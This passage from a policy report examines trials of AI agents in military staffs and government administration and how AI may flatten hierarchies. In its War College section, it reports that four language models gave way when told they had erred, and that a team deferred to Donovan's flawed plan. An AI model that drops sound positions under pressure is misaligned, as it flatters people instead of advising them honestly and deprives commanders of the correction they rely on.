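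The claim has also changed as others repeated it. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, cite Probasco for a reduction in staff during the Iraq war, fourteen years before Project Maven began. They add that the Army had not yet changed its doctrine, or the corps-level sections that coordinate artillery and air strikes, to reflect the savings. The Army had not reorganised in response to the ratio even though it had the best view of the exercises.

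### Bad advice and missing advice

Staff officers also advise commanders, including on what is wrong with a plan. The U.S. Army War College, which educates senior officers, tested AI in this advisory role in exercises with Donovan, the Scale AI platform that CSIS used to develop its staff designs.

On 18 July 2025, students on a staff course played a war game set in the Pacific. Early in its planning, one team could consult Donovan, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team anchored on this recommendation and kept reasoning from it. After half an hour the players saw that the plan could not work, but one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

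An exercise on 1 July had shown a different problem. Army strategists in training drew up an American response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator had to point out that a crisis with China could easily spread there. Wilcox and Metcalf take the omission as evidence that the model cannot reason about a situation without precedent. A lack of precedent is an odd explanation, because Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in American defence writing. Donovan may have stayed within the scenario and the students' papers, neither of which mentioned Taiwan. On this evidence it did no worse than the students, but it also failed to improve on their work, which matters for a staff that wants a second opinion.

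Both accounts come from single sessions without a comparison group, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o. Developers could also fix some of the faults Donovan showed in an earlier game, in May 2025. Donovan guessed how long units would take to move instead of calculating it, reasoned poorly about geography and could not reliably remember earlier exchanges. Wilcox and Pfaff say the programme paying for the licences could not fund improvements, so the product did not change.

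In early 2026, the War College gave its oral examination to four newer models, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). Three panels asked each model two or three of the standard questions aloud and followed up as they would with a student. The models had no course materials. All four passed, with combined grades between B and A. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. There were only eight examiners, they all knew they were grading software, and the same few people supplied many of the scores, so the differences between models are less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

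Unscripted questions test reasoning better than a written quiz, and the result weakens the claim that language models can only repeat familiar patterns. But it does not show that they can advise a commander. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the examination measures a grasp of strategic ideas and does not test decisions with serious consequences. ChatGPT also invented a reference to the college's curriculum, and every model's answers got worse as the session went on.

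The examiners' most relevant finding is that all four models gave way when challenged. When told that it had made a planning error, Claude immediately agreed. Agreeing is sometimes right, but a staff officer who abandons every position under pressure is no use to a commander who is wrong. In the July war game, a person had deferred to the software. If people and software in a headquarters defer to each other, it could adopt a bad plan that no person or model has defended on its merits.

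### Civil servants with an assistant

Trials in civilian government have mostly tested assistants that help with office work, and seldom agents that handle a case from start to finish. In a British trial from October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

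That is about 6 per cent of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If a team could pool all the time it saved, 16 people could do the work of 17. But the savings are spread in small amounts across many tasks, and people may use the time for other work or to improve what they have written. The users also estimated the savings themselves, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without a tool, especially one they enjoy using.

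The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial with 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months, and checked some of the users' claims by watching people do set tasks. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that Copilot users summarised reports and wrote e-mails a little faster and better than colleagues without it. The users made slides faster but less accurately, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and with worse results, although users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

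The two results are compatible, because people can save time on individual tasks without their department producing more. The second evaluation is the better guide for staffing decisions because it compared users with non-users and looked at the quality of the work. Copilot has improved since 2024, and a new trial might well find larger gains in spreadsheets and slides. But neither trial tested whether the software could decide a benefit claim or coordinate several departments' views on a policy. The Canadian child-welfare test by Moon and colleagues was closer to casework, and the software in that test missed the developments that took professional training to recognise.

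### The parts of the job that nobody has tested

The evidence is strongest for tasks that take in information and produce information, such as searching images, extracting tasks from an order, matching weapons to targets, and drafting documents and keeping them consistent. Software saves a great deal of time on these tasks, and experienced people can usually check the results. The evidence on planning courses of action is promising where the problem can be reduced to quantities such as fuel and distance, but there is little evidence for problems that depend on terrain, morale or the enemy's intentions.

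Coordination is the biggest gap. The chained tools in the May 2026 trial passed data to one another smoothly, but they all served the same team. A staff also has to settle disputes with other headquarters or offices, such as when two brigades want the same bridge or a ministry's lawyers object to its economists' plan. None of these trials tested whether agents could reach a settlement that both sides would respect, notice an unlawful order, or keep giving sound advice for weeks while an enemy fed them false reports.

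The trials also provide little evidence about smaller staffs, because almost all of them gave new tools to existing staffs. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs were still in place to catch the errors. A proper test would remove some of those people and check whether the orders were still right. The Scarlet Dragon exercises came closest, using a cell of 20 people, but they covered only targeting and kept every level of command in place to approve the strikes.

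## How far governments and armed forces have gone

By November 2026, software was doing many tasks for governments and armed forces and making a few kinds of decision. There was no well-documented case of a state removing a layer of hierarchy and giving its work to AI agents. Several states had removed layers or merged headquarters, but for other reasons. Ministers and generals had announced much more than they had put into service.

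### The Emirati target

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious programme. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", which, taken literally, means automating decisions on a very large scale.

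Ministers and directors general have strong reasons to show progress, because the government will assess them on how quickly they adopt the agents. Each minister also heads the team that carries out the project in their ministry, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reported that these teams set targets and the indicators for judging efficiency and productivity. Ministers may therefore help set the standards used to assess them.

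The government launched its first four agents on 20 May 2026, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to The National, the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax agent helps to verify data, and the customer-service agent finds information for staff who answer the public. The technical-support agent comes closest to working alone, because it manages IT services as well as assisting technicians. None of the four rules on tax bills or awards contracts, so officials still make those decisions.

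Most of the work over the following months was preparation. In September, the state news agency WAM reported that the first phase had consisted of training staff, surveying services and setting priorities (*Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026). In mid-October, officials were still connecting ministries to the shared platform and had not yet begun the phased rollout of agents (WAM, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI*, 2026).

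On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and the platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build, run and share agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners that will supply it. An agent called Mira is due in March 2027 and will let people apply for permits and passports in their own words. By the end of November, seven of the 24 months had passed.

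Some of the AI agents whose work is closest to a staff officer's serve ministers. In September the UAE Cabinet unveiled an "AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse draft policies and laws, connect them to past Cabinet decisions and recommend what to do, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The system also monitors how ministries implement decisions. Much of what senior civil servants do for a minister is check progress and report back, so the system could eventually make some of their posts unnecessary, though the government has not said it will remove any.

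### How to count half a government

The wording of the target has become weaker. In April the agents were to execute and decide autonomously. In November the target was "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the same technology "assistive AI". A passport office whose clerks use an agent to check photographs would meet the target as worded in November, but not as worded in April. Some of the change in wording may come from translating Arabic into English.

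The measured share of work done by agents also depends on what officials count. The plan that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, presented in May had separate 50 per cent targets for services and for institutional operations such as finance and human resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry receives 1,000 applications a week, 400 for each of two busy services and 25 for each of eight quiet ones. If it introduces agents in five of the quiet services, it has agents in 50 per cent of its services, but those services receive only 12.5 per cent of applications. If the agent in one of those five decides applications without an official judging them, agents decide 2.5 per cent of applications that way.

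| What the ministry counts | Share moved to agents |
|---|---|
| Services in which an agent takes any part | 50% |
| Applications that an agent helps to handle | 12.5% |
| Applications that an agent decides | 2.5% |

The ministry could truthfully report any of the three figures, and a minister whose assessment depends on adoption would probably choose the first. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He expected problems of trust and accountability to hold back autonomous decisions in complex areas.

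Other targets are hard to reconcile with one another. According to WAM (2026), Al Gergawi said that 80,000 trained federal employees would have the productive capacity of 800,000. The November strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half. Halving the time would double what each employee can do, but a tenfold gain would require a cut of 90 per cent. The strategy also sets a target of improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. If officials now get 95 cases in 100 right, accuracy cannot rise by 90 per cent. The target could mean removing 90 per cent of the errors, which would bring accuracy to 99.5 per cent, but nobody could check this unless the government published its current error rate.

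Al Gergawi has repeatedly said that AI does not replace people. The government is training all its federal employees and has tied the training to promotion, which fits that statement. But if 80,000 people could do the work of 800,000, then 8,000 could do what the federal government does today. The government would have to find ten times as much useful work or gradually leave posts empty. It could leave them empty without dismissing anyone, by not replacing employees who retire.

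Two central institutions have set higher targets. According to Zawya, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions, and the Presidential Court plans to convert 75 per cent of its services. The federal plan for institutional operations also includes internal audit. Automating audit would deserve more scrutiny than automating a help desk, because auditors check the rest of the government.

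### Estonia made the changes separately

Estonia, whose former chief information officer co-wrote *The Agentic State*, has automated tasks, handed decisions to software and removed a layer of administration, but it did these things at different times and mostly without AI agents.

A network of chatbots called Bürokratt answers questions on government websites. The unemployment insurance fund uses a statistical model to estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work, and a counsellor decides what help to offer.

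Family benefits come closer to an automated decision. Since 2019, when someone registers a birth, the Social Insurance Board's software has worked out which benefits the family can receive and sent the parents an offer that they only need to confirm. The software applies fixed rules to data the state already holds. It does not need an agent that exercises judgement, because the law leaves little room for discretion.

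At the start of 2018, Estonia also abolished its 15 county governments, which were central state offices between the ministries and the municipalities, and divided their work between the two. The government removed this layer through an ordinary administrative reform, years before language models could have done any of the counties' work.

Estonia has sometimes been credited with more than it has done. *Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court?* (Niiler, 2019), an article in Wired, reported that the country was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. In 2022 the Estonian justice ministry denied that it was developing one.

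### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put software called Diella in charge of public procurement and gave it the title of minister. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant on the website where Albanians obtain official documents. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Had that happened, software would have taken over some of the state decisions most exposed to corruption. Rama calls Albania a place of cousins, where everyone knows somebody, and argues that software would not favour friends.

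But Rama also said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions (quoted in El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, 2026). More than a year after the appointment, the government was only about to start building the electronic procurement system in which Diella is supposed to work, Rama said when he presented a new procurement model (the government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella is to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to, and to help draft specifications and evaluate bids, but people will still take the decisions.

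Sources disagree on the start date for AI in procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported in October that it would begin that autumn, while an undated government account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives autumn 2027. On either date, Diella was a minister for at least a year before AI had a working role in tenders.

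Prosecutors placed the director of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of tender-rigging. The allegations are unproven, but they expose a weakness in Rama's argument, because the people who build and configure the software may still have relatives to favour. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI in a system without integrity could centralise power instead of exposing abuse.

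The new model also lets ministries plan and carry out tenders through a central purchasing body. This could concentrate power more than Diella does, since fewer purchasing officials might then need to cooperate on a tender. It could also make corruption easier to detect, because inspectors would have fewer offices to watch. By Rama's own figures, contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the last full year, and AI awarded none of them.

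### American agencies cut staff and bought AI

In the United States, staff cuts and AI adoption happened together from 2025, though the timing alone does not show that one caused the other. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the federal government that year and 68,000 had joined. The net loss of 249,000 was roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce.

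Many of those who left had accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign. They came from different levels, so the offer thinned the hierarchy unevenly without removing a layer. Some agencies did reorganise. The Social Security Administration cut its regional offices from ten to four, and the Department of Health and Human Services cut its own from ten to five. Both kept a regional level, with each remaining office covering more of the country.

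Agencies were adopting AI before the cuts. The Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, counted 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. In 2025 adoption became very cheap. OpenAI, for example, offered ChatGPT to each federal agency for a year for one dollar. An agency that has just lost a tenth of its staff may well use such tools to fill the gap the cuts created, but nobody has established that they can do the missing work.

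Wired's *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents Across the US Government* (2025) described a start-up founder's plan for AI agents to take over work equivalent to 70,000 federal jobs. DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The article described a recruitment message, which is much weaker evidence than an agency's own account of AI agents filling posts.

AI also helped to choose what to cut. A DOGE engineer used a language model to mark contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025), in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, found that the tool read only the opening pages of each contract and got the value of some badly wrong. The department said that its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything. If so, the tool automated only the first sorting, and officials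 still decided which contracts to cancel.

### Agents in the American armed forces

The Pentagon has begun to turn Maven, the targeting software used in the war with Iran, from an experiment into a permanent programme. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains. When he gave the order, every combatant command already used the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon had also raised the ceiling on its contract with Palantir from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion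 a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

The paperwork that follows may affect the size of staffs more than the money does. Emelia Probasco, whose study of the 18th Airborne Corps gave the figure of 20 people, told DefenseScoop that the new status prompts the armed services to work through a standard list that includes doctrine, organisation, training and personnel. Working through it means deciding how many people a targeting cell needs. Before the change in status, commands were adding Maven to staffs designed without it. Probasco also thought Maven had grown quickly because it had so little formal structure, so the new status could slow it down.

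A former senior defence official raised a different concern in the same article. Maven could remain a system for sharing information, or commanders could start using it to direct forces. In the second case, the official feared, the military might do its targeting from the platform itself, whereas Maven had previously proposed targets for people to review. The military would then be moving from automating tasks towards handing decisions to Maven, and this could happen gradually, without an order that anyone would notice.

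On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the options will arrive "within seconds" and the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon wants the agents to speed up work that people now coordinate by hand across systems and teams. Of these programmes, Agent Network comes closest to the theory behind Jensen and Strohmeyer's smaller staffs.

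Development began with the launch, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) plans to set up a framework for agents and field the first targeting agents within the first year. It also reports a million users and nearly 40 million prompts on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service. That is about 40 prompts per user, so many may have tried it only briefly.

An intelligence security official outside the Pentagon's programme described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own AI agents, but thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). A headquarters that cuts staff officers and adds thousands of agents may need new people to supervise the agents.

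Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's computer networks, has started to build that kind of supervision. In April 2026 it set up a task force of nearly a dozen people under a colonel to develop agents for a few specialist jobs. By October it had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams normally have a few dozen people. The agents first practise in an isolated copy of a network, then work on the real one while people check and retrain them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said it treats each agent like a new human operator, giving it few permissions at first and more as it proves itself. He said none had strayed yet.

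Eubank told the same conference that a person was in the loop for all the agents' work and that he saw AI as a way to strengthen his workforce, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His command is nonetheless deciding, week by week, which tasks an agent may do without a check. A separate Army project, Griffin, goes further. It is meant to detect intruders and decide how to respond to each attack without waiting for a person, within limits that a human operator has set. Attacks can unfold faster than people can react, so network defense is a natural place for an army to hand over decisions first.

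### Headquarters that shrank without AI

The largest recent cuts to American headquarters had a justification other than AI. On 30 April 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Army to merge Army Futures Command with Training and Doctrine Command, and to merge Forces Command with the Army's two headquarters for North and South America. The mergers reduced five headquarters to two by the end of the year. Hegseth also ordered the armed forces to cut at least a fifth of their active-duty four-star posts, the most senior.

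He said he wanted to reduce duplication and create a leaner fighting force. The April order also required the Army to have AI-driven command and control in its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. This was a separate goal, and the order did not describe the software as a replacement for the staff officers who left. The mergers took place above the fighting formations, so an order from corps still passes through the same levels to reach a platoon.

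China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), removed a level of command in 2017. *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* (Saunders et al., 2019) describes how the army replaced most of its divisions and regiments with brigades. An order that used to go from group army to division, regiment and battalion now usually goes from group army to brigade and battalion. By the American one-third rule, reducing the headquarters above a platoon from five to four would raise the platoon's share of 72 hours from about nine and a half to about 14.

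The PLA also gave its new combined-arms battalions small staffs of their own to take over some of the work that the removed regiments had done. Neither the reform nor its justification depended on AI.

Evidence about AI in the PLA comes mostly from purchases, research papers and official slogans. The Chinese government has promoted "intelligentised" warfare since 2019. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Most were for uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and maintenance, and only a small share were for command and control. Reuters's *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reported a claim by researchers at a Chinese university that their system, which used the DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Much like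 the reports from the early American trials, this claim comes from the people who built the system and covers its speed, not the accuracy of its assessments.

In 2024 the South China Morning Post described a simulated "AI commander" at a PLA college. Researchers let it make top-level decisions in computer war games but confined it to the laboratory, because the Communist Party reserves command of the armed forces for itself. None of this evidence shows that a Chinese unit has cut staff because of AI. The PLA is secretive enough that it could have done so without outsiders knowing, but the public record does not support calling China the leader in AI-based flattening.

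### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether and when armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much it forces them to change their organisation. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing cost little, and many younger groups took it up, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. Horowitz expects organisations to change more easily if they are young, experiment a lot and define their purpose broadly instead of by the methods they already use.

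His theory concerns armed forces, but it fits the civil cases well. An AI assistant costs an agency little and eliminates no posts. Removing a layer may also cost little, but it ends careers and redistributes authority. The theory therefore implies that states will automate tasks quickly and remove layers slowly, which is roughly what has happened. Similarly, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly he thought the UAE had most of the computing power it needed, and that redesigning workflows and policies would be the hardest part and take years.

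The PLA is difficult to reconcile with Horowitz's emphasis on an organisation's age. It was 90 years old when it removed most of its divisions and regiments, and the U.S. Army is older still. Both changed because a political leader had the power to impose the change. Horowitz can answer that such orders are rare and that the organisation still has to make the new structure work, as the PLA had to when it created battalion staffs. But a leader's power to overrule officials probably matters as much as the organisation's age. The UAE's leaders have a great deal of that power. They can order a change and judge ministers on it without having to win a general election in the meantime.

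A lack of money probably limits automation more in armed forces than in civil agencies. A ministry can rent a commercial model, but an army needs one that runs on classified networks, keeps working when an enemy attacks those networks, and connects to its weapons. A small state might therefore automate its benefits office years before its military headquarters.

### Rivals, laws and jobs

Competition pushes states towards adoption. The UAE wants to be the first government to use agents on this scale, and Ranjan expects its Gulf neighbours to feel pressure to match it. Brandon Pugh, the U.S. Army's principal cyber adviser, argued in October that fear should not stop the Army from fully embracing AI, because attackers would use it anyway. Armies facing a strong enemy have the most to gain from faster planning, but also the most to lose if a small headquarters fails in its first battle. Rivalry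 may therefore lead them to adopt the tools and keep the staff as a backup.

Laws can slow the handover of decisions to machines in particular. Germany allows a fully automated administrative decision only where legislation authorises it and leaves the official no discretion, whereas Britain removed the basic legal obstacle to automating social security decisions in 1998. Different legal limits apply to removing layers of organisation. In the United States, Congress created many agencies and offices by statute, and a president cannot lawfully abolish those alone, although an administration can still remove their staff.

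Job protection slows flattening more than it slows automation. In May 2025 a federal judge in California blocked mass layoffs at many American agencies, but this delayed them by only about two months. In July the Supreme Court allowed the administration to go ahead while the case continued. The administration avoided much of the legal difficulty by offering employees money to leave. In the Gulf, governments have long used public jobs to share oil wealth with citizens, so dismissing large numbers of them would break a political bargain. That may be one reason Emirati officials promise that AI will not replace anyone. The promise probably makes civil servants more willing to use AI agents, but it gives up much of the saving that flattening is supposed to bring.

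### Rulers who fear their own officers

An insecure ruler may prefer an inefficient hierarchy. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built second armies alongside the regular one and gave several security agencies overlapping jobs, so that each could watch the others. Merging these organisations would save money and speed up decisions, but it would also make a coup easier, because plotters would need to win over only one organisation.

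The same fear affects the information that agents need. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, found that regimes worried about coups often restrict communication between units and reserve even small decisions for top leaders. Those restrictions make armies fight badly. They also conflict with any plan to combine every unit's reports into one shared picture, because officers who can see one another's positions can coordinate against the ruler as well as the enemy. A ruler could limit access to that picture, but would then lose much of the coordination that makes agents useful.

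China has a milder version of this arrangement. Political commissars serve alongside commanders in the PLA and share responsibility for major decisions. AI agents could take over much of the commissars' paperwork, but the party uses commissars to keep the army loyal, and it would still have that reason to keep them if planning became faster.

The argument about AI-enabled coups suggests the opposite, because a ruler who distrusts officers has the strongest motive to replace them with software. But software can have secret loyalties too, and a single network that reaches every unit would be a more valuable target than any one regiment. Such a ruler might buy separate systems for the army, the guard and the secret police, and set each to watch the others. The state would then use a lot of AI but keep all its rival chains of command.

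## Whether AI moves decisions to the top or to the front line

A ruler who keeps every chain of command can still use AI to change who decides within each one. The same software might let a general direct a platoon from a distant headquarters, or let the platoon's lieutenant settle matters that used to need a general's staff. Dorsey and Botha expect authority to move to the people closest to the work.

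Flattening an organisation can move decisions either to the top or to the front line. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that when organisations use AI to remove layers without losing capacity, their average span of control widens, so each manager supports more people on average. Managers can support more people by receiving fewer questions, which leaves more decisions to the front line, or by answering each question faster, which moves more decisions to the top.

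### Fewer questions or cheaper ones

The economist Luis Garicano treats a hierarchy as a way of using scarce knowledge. In the model that Garicano (2000) sets out in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. The manager's time then limits the size of the team. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes up a share *u* of them, and each question takes *h* hours of the manager's time. Each worker uses *h* × *u* of every hour the manager has, so

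span = 1 / (*h* × *u*).

If a manager takes half an hour to answer a question and workers refer a quarter of their problems to the manager, one manager can support 1 / (0.5 × 0.25) = 8 workers. Together the workers raise two questions an hour, which fills the manager's time.

| Situation | Manager's time per question | Share passed up | Span | Share workers settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 minutes | 1 in 4 | 8 | 75% |
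| AI helps workers solve more themselves | 30 minutes | 1 in 32 | 64 | 97% |
| AI helps the manager answer faster | 3¾ minutes | 1 in 4 | 64 | 75% |
| Faster answers, and workers ask twice as often | 3¾ minutes | 1 in 2 | 32 | 50% |
| Faster answers, and workers ask about everything | 3¾ minutes | All | 16 | 0% |

In the last row, workers make no decisions, yet the manager still supervises twice as many people as before AI. An organisation could therefore become flatter and more centralised at the same time.

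Workers would probably ask their managers more questions if answering took less time, because employers would have less reason to train them. Suppose a clerk handles one case an hour, 1 in 100 cases requires extra knowledge, and a manager's time costs £40 an hour. If each question takes the manager half an hour, a clerk who can handle those cases alone saves 20 pence per hour worked. If each takes just under four minutes, the saving is 2.5 pence. Training that costs the equivalent of 10 pence an hour is therefore worthwhile only when questions take half an hour. Software that gives the clerk the same knowledge for a penny an hour is worthwhile in both cases, and it keeps the decision with the clerk.

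### Ambassadors and nurses

Earlier office technology moved some decisions to the top and others to the front line. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) compares ambassadors with nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because instructions from home took too long to arrive. Faster communication made the job more like a spokesman's. Nurses gained authority because better information let them diagnose complaints that used to need a doctor.

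To test the idea, interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2006 and asked what they could decide without headquarters, how much their workers decided, and how many people reported to them. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers to records of the software used at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries.

Plant managers had more freedom to invest, hire and launch products in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that puts a company's orders, stocks and accounts into one system. In firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing software, factory workers had more freedom and their managers each supervised more people. Plant managers had less freedom in firms with internal networks, which make it easier to ask questions and give instructions. The networks had no clear effect on workers' freedom or on how many people each manager supervised.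 The theory does not predict how networks affect the number of people a manager supervises, because easier communication makes each question shorter but increases the number of questions.

Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy planning software. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have the software, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they delegated. The link between the software and plant managers' freedom remained.

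Bloom and colleagues found that a 60 per cent increase in the use of design and manufacturing software went with spans only 0.4 per cent wider, which would give a manager with 8 subordinates 0.03 more. They regard some of their other effects as substantial compared with those of rising education. But nothing in their results suggests that software could widen a span from 8 to 64, so AI would have to change organisations far more than earlier software did. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though both economists helped to develop the theory.

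Bloom and colleagues also discuss an older theory in which leaders delegate because subordinates know more, even though those subordinates may want different things. Software that gives leaders as much information as their subordinates removes that reason to delegate. Their data fit this theory less well, since planning software was associated with more delegation. The theory may fit states better than factories, especially where rulers fear their officers.

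### When the software answers the question

Company networks carried questions to people who could answer them, but an AI model can answer some itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds such AI to Garicano's model. Firms in the paper have at most two layers: workers, who handle routine problems, and "solvers", who help with exceptions. Every AI agent has the same fixed level of knowledge.

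If AI agents can work alone but can solve only the problems that workers can, they take over routine tasks, and some people move up to become solvers, who handle exceptions. If agents can solve the same problems as solvers, workers take their questions to the agents, and the least expert solvers return to routine work. Each remaining solver supports more people or agents, because they can solve more problems without help. Agents that can only give advice help the least knowledgeable workers most, because they answer these workers' questions without competing for their jobs.

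In a benefits office, for example, a clerk who is unsure about a claim now asks a team leader or a specialist unit. With an AI adviser, the clerk would ask the software instead, and fewer questions would reach senior staff. By Garicano's measure, the decision has stayed at the front line. But the clerk may know no more than before, and the answer depends on a model that somebody else chose and configured.

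The model also assumes that workers pass problems up only because they lack the knowledge to solve them. In ministries and armies, they pass many up because only a senior person has the authority to decide them. If the law reserves one case in 16 for a senior official, and each reserved case takes half an hour, the span cannot exceed 32, however much the clerks know.

Automating the easy cases can even narrow a manager's span. If agents take over the easier half of the work from the earlier team of eight, who pass up a quarter of their problems, four people can handle the rest. Those four still raise two questions an hour because the hard cases remain, so the manager is as busy as before with half as many subordinates. For the same reason, an office of 4,096 workers that gave seven-eighths of its casework to agents would need more than 73 managers for the remaining 512 workers, unless their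 cases were no harder than average.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, reach a similar result in a fuller model. In all four cases they consider, with AI either replacing or assisting either workers or experts, the span of control first narrows and later widens as the technology improves. When AI assists workers, for example, firms can hire less knowledgeable people, who at first bring more problems to the experts. Xu and colleagues call it counterproductive to flatten a hierarchy in advance, because the remaining experts would become a bottleneck. They assume that more capable models do not automatically make fewer errors, so people must keep checking. If error rates fall quickly, spans could start to widen much sooner.

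Two studies from 2025 that Xu and colleagues cite fit the narrowing stage. In one, early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent after 2022, while senior employment held steady or rose. In the other, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters and kept most of their senior staff. But both studies counted jobs, and a firm can lose junior staff without changing who makes which decisions.

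*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of a call centre, found that an AI assistant helped less experienced staff most and that customers became less likely to ask for a manager. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) found that open-source software developers with an AI coding assistant spent less time managing projects and worked more on their own. Both results suggest that AI can move decisions to the front line, but in both cases front-line workers had received the tool. Neither study tested software that helps senior managers watch and direct their staff, which might well have the opposite effect.

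### Generals over the battlefield

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld argues that commanders who lack information can either collect and process more of it, or organise their forces to need less by letting each unit handle its own part of the task. He thinks armies that relied on independent units usually did better.

His account of the Vietnam War describes the trouble with collecting more information. American commanders had plenty of radios and helicopters, so a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead, with the brigade and division commanders above that. Each could radio him for an explanation while he was trying to fight.

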